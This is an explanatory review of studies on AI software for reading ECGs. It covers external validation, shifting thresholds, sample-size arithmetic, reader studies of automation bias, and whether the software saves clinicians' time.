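A team at University Medical Center Utrecht, in the Netherlands, studied DELTAnet, a network that sorts ECGs into four classes by how soon a cardiologist should see them: normal, abnormal but not acute, subacute, and acute. They took the first ECG of each adult who had one in October 2019 in the emergency room, at pre-operative screening, or in a ward or outpatient clinic outside cardiology. They excluded 48 of the 1,061 patients because the recordings were poor, which left 1,013. The doctors did not see DELTAnet's output.

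The reference standard was the final diagnosis in the medical record, which could draw on laboratory tests and angiograms. The AUROC, averaged over all pairs of classes, was 0.96. GE's rule-based program scored 0.78 after the team translated the program's statements into the same four classes.

These averages are a poor guide to performance on the acute class, where a miss is dangerous. DELTAnet labelled 82 ECGs acute. Its sensitivity of 96% and PPV of 27% for that class imply that it found 22 of 23 acute cases and raised 60 false alarms. With only 23 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to nearly 100%. The missed patient had chest pain, an unusual ST elevation and a narrowed coronary artery.

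The team report that only 2.6% of all ECGs were acute flags that needed no follow-up. Doctors did not consult a cardiologist for 27 of the 82 flagged patients, so about a third of the flags needed no follow-up. In 15 of the 27, the abnormality was already present on earlier ECGs, which DELTAnet cannot take into account.

In an earlier test, DELTAnet's sensitivity for acute ECGs was only 79%. The reference in that test came from a panel that saw only the tracings and called many ST-segment abnormalities acute. Sensitivity was higher in Utrecht mainly because the reference there drew on medical records, which showed that such abnormalities often were not acute.

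The new reference standard still reflected the ECG findings more than the patient's actual condition. Some people with unstable angina or a heart attack had no abnormality on their ECG at the time, and "normal" counted as a correct answer for them. The team also ordered no extra tests, so they could not find heart attacks that the hospital had missed. Two of the researchers had founded the company that licensed DELTAnet.

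### Heart attacks in 18 Korean emergency departments

An emergency doctor wants to know whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack, whatever the ECG looks like. The main test is a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and the result often takes an hour. Software that could rule out a heart attack in some patients from the first ECG would spare them that wait.

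Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence applied to electrocardiogram to rule out acute myocardial infarction*, tested AiTiA MI, a neural network that scores ECGs for heart attack risk. Their study, ROMIAE, ran in 18 South Korean emergency departments from March 2022 to October 2023, and none of the hospitals had supplied training data. The network scored each patient's first ECG from 0 to 100, and the doctors did not see the score. Scores below 3 meant low risk and scores of 48.5 or more meant high risk, thresholds the researchers had set in advance. Two emergency specialists at each hospital decided from the records whether the patient had had a heart attack, and a third settled disagreements.

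Of the 8,493 patients analysed, 1,586 (18.6%) had a heart attack. The network's AUROC was 0.878. The HEART score, a points system that combines the patient's history, age, risk factors, ECG and troponin, had an AUROC of 0.877. The AUROC was 0.846 for the doctors' estimates after examining the patient and reading the ECG, and 0.798 for the first troponin test.

The troponin AUROC of 0.798 is misleadingly low because Lee and colleagues scored troponin as a yes-or-no test, above or below the upper limit of normal. The AUROC of a yes-or-no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here 75.6% and 83.9%. Doctors also use the difference between a slightly raised level and a very high one, which this scoring ignores.

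The network classified 697 patients as low risk, and 6 of them (0.86%) had a heart attack. That is below the 1% that emergency doctors in one survey were willing to accept. The HEART score classified more than four times as many patients as low risk (3,106), but 47 of them (1.5%) had a heart attack, which is above that limit.

ROMIAE's main weakness is enrolment. Of the 25,935 patients who came to the 18 departments with a suspected heart attack, only a third were analysed. The study required written consent, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that excluding patients with missing or noisy data may have introduced bias. The network did worse in people aged 65 or over and in those with heart failure or kidney disease, so its measured accuracy could well have been lower with everyone included if such people were more common among the missing two-thirds. Medical AI, which makes the software,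 helped to fund the study and employed several of the researchers. A randomised follow-up with 4,670 planned patients is due to finish in February 2028, according to *ROMIAE 2 Trial*, Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry.

### The same product in Europe

Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis*, tested the next version of AiTiA MI on European patients. Medical AI had tuned this version partly on ROMIAE patients, and it had reached an AUROC of 0.91 in Korea. The European patients came from two studies of chest pain. APACE enrolled people in several countries from 2006 to 2020 and asked for written consent. APACE-Light included all eligible patients at one hospital in Basel, Switzerland, from 2019 to 2021. The researchers later ran the software on the stored first ECGs without retraining it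 or changing the thresholds from Korea.

| | ROMIAE | APACE | APACE-Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of AiTiA MI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patients with a heart attack | 18.6% | 19% | 18% |
| AUROC of the software | 0.878 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of the first troponin test | 0.798 (yes or no) | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Patients cleared by the software | 697 | 706 | 1,437 |
| Heart attacks among those cleared | 6 | 23 | 34 |

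In both European groups the software was much less accurate than troponin, which this time was scored by its actual level. In APACE the software also did worse than the emergency doctors, whose judgement 90 minutes after arrival scored 0.86. By then they had seen the first troponin result.

The threshold for clearing patients was meant to catch 99% of heart attacks. In APACE it caught 97.6%, missing 23 of 968. The software cleared 706 patients, including those 23, so about one in 31 cleared patients (3.3%) was having a heart attack. In ROMIAE it was one in 116.

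Most of the missed heart attacks were less urgent kinds. None of the 23 was a STEMI, a heart attack identified by a set amount of ST elevation, and only one involved a blocked or nearly blocked artery. Thirteen were type 2 heart attacks, in which the heart muscle runs short of oxygen for some reason other than a clot, such as a very fast heartbeat. In APACE-Light, though, three of the 34 missed patients had a STEMI. Champetier and colleagues also tried lower thresholds, but none raised both the sensitivity and the share of cleared patients without a heart attack above 99%.

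Part of the decline comes from a different mix of heart attacks. Type 2 made up 20% of them in APACE and only 5% in ROMIAE, and the software missed fewer when Champetier and colleagues reduced the share of type 2 cases to match ROMIAE. STEMI made up 16% of heart attacks in APACE and 40% in ROMIAE. The first version's AUROC in ROMIAE was 0.971 for STEMI and 0.814 for the rest, which gives the overall 0.878 when weighted by number of patients. With APACE's mix, the average would be 0.84. If the second version behaved like the first, the difference in STEMI share therefore explains less than half of the drop to 0.78.

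Other differences may account for the rest. Most of the European ECGs came from Schiller machines, and most of the Korean ones from GE machines. The two teams may also have applied the definition of a heart attack differently. The software did particularly badly in patients with left bundle branch block, with an AUROC of 0.73 in APACE and 0.68 in APACE-Light.

The comparison with troponin is not quite fair to the software. The international definition of a heart attack requires a change in troponin but not in the ECG, so troponin is partly built into the reference standard. The ECG is also ready sooner. Still, adding the software's score to the troponin level raised the AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.95 in APACE and from 0.93 to 0.95 in APACE-Light. Using the software first and troponin second did not catch the patients the software had missed, because patients it cleared did not go on to the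 troponin step. Several of Medical AI's staff co-authored this study too, and they deserve credit for publishing an unflattering result.

### Thresholds that do not travel

AUROC can stay high at a new hospital even when the same threshold misses many more patients. Liu and colleagues tested the outpatient network for low ejection fraction, whose PPV was only 6.9%, on 7,645 people at two hospitals, and Lin and colleagues list both sets of results. Sensitivity fell from 92.6% at the hospital where the developers built the network to 63.6% at the second, although AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.945 and specificity barely changed.

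This drop is based on very few patients. Only about 0.5% of the outpatients had the condition, and the percentages are consistent with the network finding 25 of 27 cases at the first hospital and 7 of 11 at the second. Finding 7 of 11 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 31% to 89%. If the network were equally sensitive at both hospitals, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in 20.

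The AUROC stayed high because the four missed patients still ranked near the top. For the AUROC to reach 0.945, they must have scored higher than at least 85% of the healthy patients on average, though still below the threshold the developers had set.

Another network for low ejection fraction, from the Mayo Clinic, had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7% on Mayo's own patients. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* applied it to 4,277 adults aged 35 to 69 from two Russian cities, of whom 0.6% had the condition. At Mayo's threshold, the specificity rose to 97.4% but the sensitivity fell to 26.9% (7 of 26 cases). Scores had evidently shifted downwards for people with and without the condition, though the AUROC was still 0.82.

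Scores can also shift upwards. Lin and colleagues cite a network that predicts death within five years. Its specificity fell from 75.8% where it was developed to 32.8% in UK Biobank, a large group of British volunteers, so it flagged most of the people there who survived.

A hospital can correct a shift by setting the threshold using its own patients, but it then needs a second set of patients to test that threshold. Both sets must include enough patients with the condition, and few hospitals have that many when the condition affects one outpatient in 200.

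### A larger test at four American sites

*Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) included enough sick patients. It tested a later version of the Mayo network, which the company Anumana had turned into a product, at four US sites that had not supplied its main training data. The study was retrospective but had much of the rigor of a prospective one. Every patient had an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG, and the researchers fixed the software, its threshold and the pass criterion in advance. To pass, the product needed the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity to both exceed 80%.

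The algorithm passed, with an AUROC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 84.5% (interval 82.2% to 86.6%) and a specificity of 83.6%. Of the 13,960 patients, 1,096 (7.9%) had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Sensitivity and specificity were both above 80% at each of the four sites, which suggests that this threshold works across hospitals, at least in the United States.

The PPV was 30.5%, so about 2,110 of the flags were false alarms. About 470 of the false alarms were in patients with an ejection fraction between 41% and 49%, which is below normal but above the study's limit. The network was better at finding the most severe cases, and flagged 92.3% of patients whose ejection fraction was 30% or less.

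The 13,960 patients were left from an original 16,000 after the software rejected 2,040 ECGs, 1,719 of them because of a filter setting on the ECG machine that it could not handle. Each site had supplied 4,000 patients, but Montefiore Medical Center in New York lost 1,283, almost a third, while Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston lost 32. A hospital with Montefiore's settings would have to change its machines before the software would be of much use.

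Carter and colleagues also recalculated the results with every rejected ECG counted as a wrong answer. Sensitivity fell to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%, both below the 80% bar. This method is deliberately harsh, because a doctor who gets no answer can still order an echocardiogram. But the results are closer than the headline figures to what a hospital would get from the software on all its ECGs.

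These were also patients whose doctors had ordered an echocardiogram, and 24% already had a diagnosis of heart failure, so the PPV would be lower in a screening programme. Anumana paid for the study, and Mayo and several of the researchers stand to gain from sales.

The result is consistent with other studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled this study with four other external tests of networks for detecting low ejection fraction, covering 101,875 patients, and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. One of the five tests had a sensitivity of 92% but a specificity of only 65%, mostly because of the threshold it used. Another had a sensitivity and specificity of 100% but included only six cases.

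### Rare conditions and false alarms

Prevalence matters even more for emergencies, which are rare among all the ECGs that a hospital records. Suppose that 40 of 10,000 ECGs come from patients with a blocked coronary artery, and that the software finds 95% of them, or 38. If its specificity is 99.8%, it also raises 20 false alarms among the other 9,960 ECGs, and the PPV is 38 out of 58, or 66%. If its specificity is 1.8 points lower, at 98%, there are 199 false alarms and the PPV is 38 out of 237, or 16%.

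Rounding can hide a difference in specificity that has a large effect on positive predictive value (PPV). In *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, a Swedish study of 24,511 patients with chest pain, a neural network had a specificity of 99% and a PPV of 51%, while the standard ST-elevation criteria had a specificity of 98% and a PPV of 17%. The network's PPV was higher partly because it also found more of the blocked arteries.

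A hospital can raise the PPV by running the software only on people who are more likely to have a blocked artery. If the software read only the ECGs of patients with chest pain, and 5% of those patients had a blocked artery, a specificity of 98% would give a PPV of 71%. The specificity would probably fall below 98%, though, because people with chest pain have more abnormal ECGs than people awaiting a routine operation.

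### How many patients a study needs

How precisely a study can measure sensitivity depends on the number of patients with the condition, not the total number of patients. The usual formula for the number of cases needed is 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*², where *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error on either side at 95% confidence. For an expected sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 2 percentage points, a study needs 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02², or about 456 cases.

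A study would reach 456 cases after about 2,450 patients in an emergency department like those in ROMIAE, where 18.6% of patients had a heart attack. If only 0.4% of ECGs come from someone with a blocked artery, the study would need about 114,000 ECGs to reach 456 cases, and would have to establish reliably for each ECG whether the artery was blocked. At that rate, Utrecht's 1,013 patients would include about four such cases.

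Carter and colleagues instead planned their study to have a 90% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeded 80% if it was really 85%, which takes 617 patients with a low ejection fraction. They did not know how common the condition would be at the four sites, so they assumed 5%, which meant 12,340 patients, and raised this to 16,000 to allow for unusable ECGs.

Specificity is much easier to measure, because nearly everyone is healthy. If specificity is 98%, 10,000 consecutive ECGs are enough to measure it to within about 0.3 percentage points. A hospital that records 20,000 ECGs a year could therefore measure its false alarms by running the software silently for six months. Measuring sensitivity for blocked arteries to within 2 points would take it nearly six years, and the supplier would probably have changed the software by then. A practical compromise is to measure specificity locally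 and estimate sensitivity from several hospitals that pool every confirmed case of a blocked artery. The pool must include patients whose first ECG aroused no suspicion and whose blockage was found days later, because software is most likely to miss those cases.

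## Testing clinicians and software together

Even when software does well on new patients, a clinician may ignore a correct reading or accept a wrong one. The separate accuracies of the clinician and the software therefore don't determine how accurate they are together. Researchers measure their combined accuracy in reader studies, in which clinicians interpret ECGs with and without the software's output.

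### How a reader study works

In the simplest design, the same clinicians read the same ECGs twice, first alone and then with the software's output. They may remember an ECG from the first round, so researchers leave a gap of some weeks, called a washout period. They may also improve with practice or get tired, regardless of the software. To deal with that, a crossover design has half the readers start with the software and half without, and then swaps them.

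Another solution is never to show anyone the same ECG twice. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, describe how Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti did this in 2003 with internal medicine residents. They made two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group read set A alone and set B with the computer's interpretation, and the other group did the reverse. The swap would have cancelled any remaining difference in difficulty between the sets.

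If a program is right on 90 of 100 ECGs, researchers can see how readers respond to a wrong answer on only ten, so they often plant wrong answers. In *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals*, 30 fellows (doctors training in a specialty), half of them in cardiology, read 100 ECGs in three phases: with no suggested diagnosis, with one and with four. Half of the single suggestions were deliberately wrong. This design provides many more wrong answers to study, but readers who notice that half the suggestions are wrong will probably stop trusting them. The experiment may then understate how much a program that is usually right influences readers.

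Researchers should report the clinicians' accuracy separately for ECGs that the software got right and ECGs that it got wrong. If the software is right on a share *p* of ECGs, and clinicians who see its output are right on a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the rest, their overall accuracy is *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*. The overall figure alone doesn't show how accurate clinicians are when the software is wrong, and it applies only when the software errs as often as it did in the study.

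### When the computer is wrong

In a study by Tsai and colleagues, when the computer had read an ECG correctly, residents were right 53% of the time working alone and 68% of the time when they saw its reading. When the computer had misread the ECG, they were right 57% of the time alone and 48% of the time when they saw its reading.

The residents' accuracy rose 15 points when the computer's reading was correct and fell 9 points when it was wrong, so the computer would help them on average as long as it was right more than 9 ÷ (9 + 15), or 37.5%, of the time. With a program that is right on 90% of ECGs, their accuracy would rise from 53% to 66%. This is still far below the program's own 90%, because the residents misread about a third of the ECGs even when the computer gave them the correct answer. In this experiment, automation bias reduced accuracy less than the failure to accept correct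 readings did, but it harms patients whose ECGs the doctor would have read correctly alone.

Lindow and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in which primary care physicians assessed simulated cases. The computer's readings made them more accurate and 25% faster. But the computer's rhythm diagnosis was wrong on two of the ECGs, and only 24% of the physicians corrected one error and 10% the other. Some would probably have misread the rhythm without the computer, so its influence was smaller than those percentages suggest.

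An erroneous computer interpretation can also change what a doctor does without changing how the doctor reads the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, showed 105 residents the same ECG, some of them with an erroneous computer interpretation. The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30% of those given the erroneous interpretation recommended revascularisation (a procedure to reopen or bypass a narrowed artery), against 10% of the others. Even among residents who agreed that the ECG showed ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), the figures were 54% and 25%. Perhaps the printed interpretation made them surer of a diagnosis they had already considered. The experiment used only one ECG, so the size of the effect can't be generalised, but a study that scored only ECG readings would not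 have detected it.

The largest effects come from outside cardiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% accurate when the suggestion was right and 19.8% accurate when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Even if correct suggestions had raised the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 80% to 100%, the system would have had to be right about three-quarters of the time to help them more than it harmed them.

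These falls are several times as large as the residents' 9 points, but they are measured from a different baseline, the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice. The radiologists had also just seen the system succeed ten times in a row, whereas residents come to an ECG machine with a low opinion of it. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study, found that most clinicians distrusted the computer's reading, and several had learned as students to ignore it. One recalled an ECG with "STEMI" printed at the top on which they could find no STEMI. That reading was stressful for a clinician who disagreed with it. Such distrust doesn't seem to protect clinicians fully, since the physicians in the older experiments mostly left the wrong rhythm in place.

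### When the software outperforms its readers

The older experiments used rule-based programs, which cardiologists could generally outperform. Some neural networks now outscore the people who are supposed to check them, and three reader studies have tested people working with such networks.

EchoNext analyzes ECGs for signs of structural heart disease, such as faulty valves, weak pumping or thickened muscle, which normally takes an echocardiogram to find. Its developers published their reader study, which used a test set of 150 tracings, in *Nature* in 2025. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital group where some of them work, 13 cardiologists made 3,200 readings, half of them with EchoNext's help. Ding, Wang and colleagues tested MyoECG, a network for detecting diseases of the heart muscle, with six cardiologists and 403 ECGs (*Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically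 grounded cardiomyopathy detection*, 2026). Huang, Zeng and colleagues simulated emergency work at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai with six cardiologists and 238 ECGs covering 50 kinds of finding (*Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, 2026).

| | Cardiologists alone | Cardiologists with the software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
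| EchoNext | 64% | 69% | 77% |
| MyoECG | 65% | 74% | 83% |
| Ruijin simulation | 77% | 84% | 82% |

With EchoNext's help, the cardiologists closed 5 of the 13 points between their score and the software's. Copying its answer every time would have closed all 13, and adopting its answer in a random 38% of their disagreements would have gained them the same 5 points (5 ÷ 13 = 0.38). The scores are therefore consistent with cardiologists taking some of the advice without being able to tell good advice from bad. If the cardiologists' mistakes were unrelated to the software's, a reader who could always tell which was right would have scored about 92%. AJMC (2025) quotes the developers as saying that the gap "warrants further exploration".

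This is probably because nobody had taught the cardiologists this task. Pierre Elias, who led the project, says medical schools teach that an ECG can't reveal structural heart disease. Since the disease often leaves no visible sign, having a cardiologist check the software by reading the same tracing adds little. It may even harm patients, because when the cardiologist rejects a correct flag, the patient goes without an echocardiogram.

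In Ding and colleagues' study, six cardiologists read every ECG alone, then read it again in a new order after a one-month washout, this time with MyoECG's probability and yes-or-no answer. Of the 2,418 pairs of answers, 317 went from wrong to right (about 37% of the initial mistakes) and 100 went from right to wrong (about 6% of the initially correct answers). Some of the 100 may be unrelated to MyoECG, because a reader can answer differently a month later for no particular reason. Practice may also account for part of the gain, since all six read alone first. A control group that read twice without help would have settled both points.

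The mix of patients limits what a hospital can conclude from this test. Of the 403 people, 260 had the disease, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 64.5%, almost the same as the cardiologists alone. In three large collections where between 0.2% and 2.4% of people had the disease, MyoECG's PPV ranged from 1.6% to 11%. Deferring to the software more often would have raised the cardiologists' scores in the reader study, but in a general hospital it would mean accepting many false alarms.

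Ruijin is the only place where cardiologists using the software did better than the software alone. The percentages correspond to 200 of 238 ECGs read correctly by cardiologists with the software's help, 195 by the software alone, 184 by cardiologists with unlimited time and 161 by cardiologists under time pressure. A difference of five ECGs is too small to establish that cardiologists using the software were better than the software alone.

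The results are more persuasive when split into common and rare findings. On common findings, the cardiologists raised the software's specificity from 91.6% to 98.9%, while sensitivity fell only from 83.7% to 82.0%. They dismissed most of its false alarms and kept nearly all of its correct answers. On rare findings, sensitivity was 46.9% for cardiologists alone, 59.2% for the software and 71.4% for the two together, which fits 23, 29 and 35 out of 49. Cardiologists learn to recognize most of these rare findings but may not think of them under pressure. The software listed its five most likely diagnoses for each ECG, and such a list can remind cardiologists of diagnoses and is easy to check against the tracing.

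One senior cardiologist at Ruijin set the reference diagnoses after reviewing all the diagnoses made. If the reviewed diagnoses included the software's suggestions, automation bias in that cardiologist would have raised the scores of both the software and the assisted cardiologists. Huang and colleagues also do not report a washout period or the order in which the cardiologists worked.

### What changes to routine reports can show

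Hospital archives record physicians' routine work, whereas readers in an experiment know they are being scored. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians altered 31.3% of the provisional reports. The pattern of the changes is more informative than the total. Chiu and colleagues counted 7,290 removals of ischaemia-related terms and only 869 additions. Physicians also removed 58.2% of the pacemaker-related terms that the program had printed.

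The program probably overcalls ischaemia, but physicians would also delete more ischaemia statements than they added if they questioned printed findings more readily than they looked for missed ones. Separating the two effects would require a new reading of the ECGs by someone who had seen neither the program's report nor the physicians' edited version.

How often physicians change automated reports also varies by reader. The eight busiest readers removed 76.0% of the pacemaker terms, and their colleagues removed 51.3%. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The most senior group changed a much smaller share than the 16-to-23-year group, although Chiu and colleagues describe the rate as rising with experience. They excluded physicians who changed more than 95% of their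 reports.

Most importantly, the rate at which physicians change reports doesn't measure the mistakes they leave in. Suppose one hospital's program gets 10% of reports wrong and the physicians correct all of them. Another hospital's program gets 20% wrong and the physicians correct half. Both hospitals record changes to 10% of reports, but the second also files 10% with the mistake uncorrected. A falling rate could mean that the program has improved or that physicians have stopped checking.

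### From a wrong reading to a prescription

Lindow and colleagues did carry out a fresh reading for one diagnosis. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which hinder clotting and can cause serious bleeding. They treat atrial flutter the same way. A false diagnosis exposes the patient to the bleeding risk for no benefit.

The study covered all 31 primary care centres in Kronoberg, a region in southern Sweden, during the first half of 2016. The centres used a rule-based program from the University of Glasgow, which reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in 988 adults. Two experienced readers reviewed those ECGs, and a third specialist joined them for the ones that looked wrong. The program was wrong in 89 patients (9%), including 7% of its diagnoses of fibrillation and 34% of those of flutter. In about half of the 89, extra heartbeats had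 made a normal rhythm irregular. Movement and other interference also contributed to the errors. In one printed example, a patient's moving left leg produced waves that the program took for flutter.

The primary care doctor's interpretation was recorded in 77 of the 89 cases, and in 36 of those (47%) the doctor had accepted the false diagnosis. Twelve patients started anticoagulants, one a beta-blocker and one digoxin (both slow the heart). Doctors sent ten people to an emergency department and referred one for cardioversion, a procedure to reset the rhythm. About one in 82 of the program's diagnoses therefore led to unnecessary anticoagulant treatment. Nearly half of the 89 patients had come for a scheduled check-up and only 3% because of palpitations, so the ECG was often the only reason to suspect a rhythm problem.

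None of the 12 had a major bleed, but this is weak reassurance. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, so only 0.3 to 0.5 would be expected among 12 patients in a year. The false diagnosis may affect these patients for longer, since the records showed a correction for only five of the 12, and a diagnosis tends to stay with a patient and influence later decisions.

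Hospital doctors have done better at catching these errors. In a 2004 study by Bogun and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues summarise, GE's programs were wrong on 19% of the ECGs they labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter. Physicians left 24% of the 382 misreadings uncorrected, and 42% of the patients concerned had their care changed as a result. In a later hospital study by Hwan Bae and colleagues, a Philips program was wrong on 9% and physicians corrected 85% of the errors. The Swedish program was as accurate as the Philips one, so the difference in uncorrected errors came mainly from the readers. All of these studies started from ECGs that the computer had called abnormal, so they can't be used to measure how many people's atrial fibrillation it missed.

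### Which oversight the evidence favours

One proposal is that clinicians should read the ECG before they see the software's answer, so that its mistakes don't influence them. Suppose a clinician and a program are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated. If they read separately, they disagree on 18% of ECGs, which a second clinician can settle, and are both wrong on only 1%. Now suppose the clinician sees the program's answer first and accepts half of the mistakes they would otherwise have caught. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of ECGs, and nobody knows to review these because the two answers agree.

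The evidence for reading the ECG before seeing the computer's answer is indirect. The residents in Tsai and colleagues' experiment scored 9 points lower when they could see a wrong answer from the start, but none of the experiments compared seeing the answer first with seeing it second. Reading first would also lose much of the 25% time saving that Hillson and colleagues measured, and hospitals would have to stop their machines from printing a diagnosis at the top of the page. It seems most worthwhile for readers who are still learning and for ECGs where a wrong answer leads straight to treatment, such as when staff call out the catheter-laboratory team because of a false heart-attack reading.

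The evidence for reviewing every report is firmer, provided that the reviewer is good at reading ECGs. Primary care doctors corrected 53% of the false rhythm diagnoses in Kronoberg, while hospital physicians elsewhere corrected 76% and 85%. In nine Swedish cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who got the rhythm right every time. At Ruijin, specialists removed most of the software's false alarms on common findings. A rule that "a physician" must confirm each report does not guarantee similar results, because the physician may not be good at reading ECGs.

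An over-read may also come too late if it arrives after the treatment decision. Lindow and colleagues suggest an expert check at the point where a mistake would lead to a long-term prescription. Every Swedish patient who starts anticoagulants already goes through a specialised service, and its physicians could over-read the ECG behind the diagnosis. They would see only a small fraction of all ECGs, but those are the ones where an error does the most harm.

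Reviewing only the cases that the software flags saves the most time, but reviewers may not catch findings the software missed. Among the 193 misread ECGs in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, 57% contained a false finding and 58% lacked a true one. About 43% therefore had only omissions, which a reviewer checking just the printed statements would not have caught. At Ruijin the software missed 20 of the 49 rare findings, though unaided cardiologists missed 26. A hospital that adopts this kind of review needs a reliable estimate of the software's sensitivity, which can take several hundred confirmed cases, as the calculation for blocked arteries showed.

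If a condition leaves no visible sign on the ECG, another test is a more useful check than a cardiologist's review of the tracing. EchoNext's developers ran it silently for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, and it flagged about 9% of them. Over the following year, 55% of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram as part of their usual care, and nearly three-quarters of those had structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for a first echocardiogram. The rate would probably be lower among the other 45%, whose doctors had seen no need for a scan. Even so, a cardiologist who rejected flags after rereading the ECG would probably discard many correct ones. Cardiologists can contribute more by using the patient's symptoms and earlier tests, which EchoNext does not use, to decide how soon a flagged patient needs the scan.

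## Counting the work saved and the work added

The usual argument for ECG software is that it saves more staff time than it takes up, including time spent on review. Accuracy figures can't show whether this is true. A workload study has to record who reads the ECG, how long the reading takes, how many findings someone must check, and which tests follow.

Suppose a cardiologist spends one minute on each of 1,000 ECGs. If software clears 700 and the cardiologist reads only the other 300, the hospital saves 700 minutes. If the software's false alarms also cause 35 extra appointments of 20 minutes each, those appointments cancel the saving. Fewer false alarms would cancel it if they also led to extra echocardiograms.

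Software can also save one person's time while adding to another's. If it replaces a technician's work, it may send more findings to a cardiologist, whose time is scarcer. Where a physician must over-read every report, as Kligfield and colleagues recommend, software can shorten a reading but can't eliminate the need for it.

### How long a reading takes

Few studies have timed ECG readers. In *Quantifying Emergency Physician Interruptions due to Electrocardiogram Review*, by Ioannides, Brownstein and colleagues, a research assistant watched emergency physicians for 20 shifts, totaling 150 hours, and logged 211 ECG reviews. Three-quarters took less than 30 seconds. Even at a minute each, all 211 would have taken only 3.5 hours, or 2.3% of the physicians' time. But 102 of the reviews interrupted another task, most often work in the electronic record. The interruptions are probably a greater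 burden on these doctors than the time spent reading.

Software can save little time on a routine 10-second ECG. In the Ruijin simulation, Huang and colleagues discreetly timed the cardiologists and found that the software's list of likely diagnoses cut the average reading by 36 seconds, which would save 200 hours a year over 20,000 ECGs. The saving would be much smaller in ordinary work, because a doctor who reads an ECG in under 30 seconds can't save 36, and the Ruijin test contained many more rare findings than a normal day does.

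Automated analysis can save more work on long recordings. *Revolutionizing electrocardiography*, a 2025 review, describes a test on 1,000 ambulatory recordings in which analysis with a neural network was 25% faster than with a conventional system. The test is probably from *Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 study by Fiorina, Maupain and colleagues. Some of that study's researchers were from Cardiologs, a company in the field.

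### Replacing the technician

A two-week recording contains more than a million heartbeats. Typically a technician reviews it with a rule-based program, corrects the program's labels and chooses episodes for a report, and the physician sees only the report. The company Medicalgorithmics built DeepRhythmAI, a set of neural networks, to do the technician's part. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test of it.

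The study used recordings from 14,606 American patients whose doctors had ordered monitoring between 2016 and 2019, for 14 days on average. One of 167 certified technicians had read each recording at the time, and the researchers later ran DeepRhythmAI on the same signals. They concentrated on five "critical" arrhythmias:

- atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds
- supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles, lasting at least 30 seconds
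- ventricular tachycardia lasting at least 10 seconds
- a pause of at least 3.5 seconds
- complete AV block, in which no impulses pass from the atria to the ventricles

A script picked random 34-second strips in which the software, the technician or both had reported a rhythm of interest. Seventeen panels of three physicians, mostly cardiologists, labelled 5,235 strips beat by beat without knowing who had reported what. Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues report in a companion post that the panels spent more than 1,500 hours on this. That is about 17 minutes of physicians' time per strip, which helps explain why such thorough reference standards are rare.

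The software's sensitivity for critical arrhythmias was 98.6%, against 80.3% for the technicians. Scaled to 1,000 patients, the results look like this:

| Per 1,000 patients | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Critical arrhythmias found | 226 | 182 |
| Critical arrhythmias missed | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms, summed over the five rhythms | 91 | 38 |
| False alarms, from the median daily rate | 168 | 70 |

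The two rows of false alarms differ because of how Johnson and colleagues report them. They give a median of 12 false alarms per 1,000 patient-days for the software and 5 for the technicians. Monitoring 1,000 patients for 14 days makes 14,000 patient-days, which gives 168 and 70 false alarms. These aren't true totals, because they are calculated from medians and the rates are very skewed. The middle half of the values runs from 6 to 74 for the software and from 2 to 153 for the technicians. Adding up the separate figures for the five rhythms gives 91 and 38. By both calculations, the software raises about 2.4 times as many false alarms as the technicians.

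On the lower count, the software would send physicians 317 findings to check instead of 220. Of the extra 97, 44 would be real arrhythmias and 53 would be false alarms. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take about 50 minutes per 1,000 patients, a small amount of work for 41 fewer missed arrhythmias.

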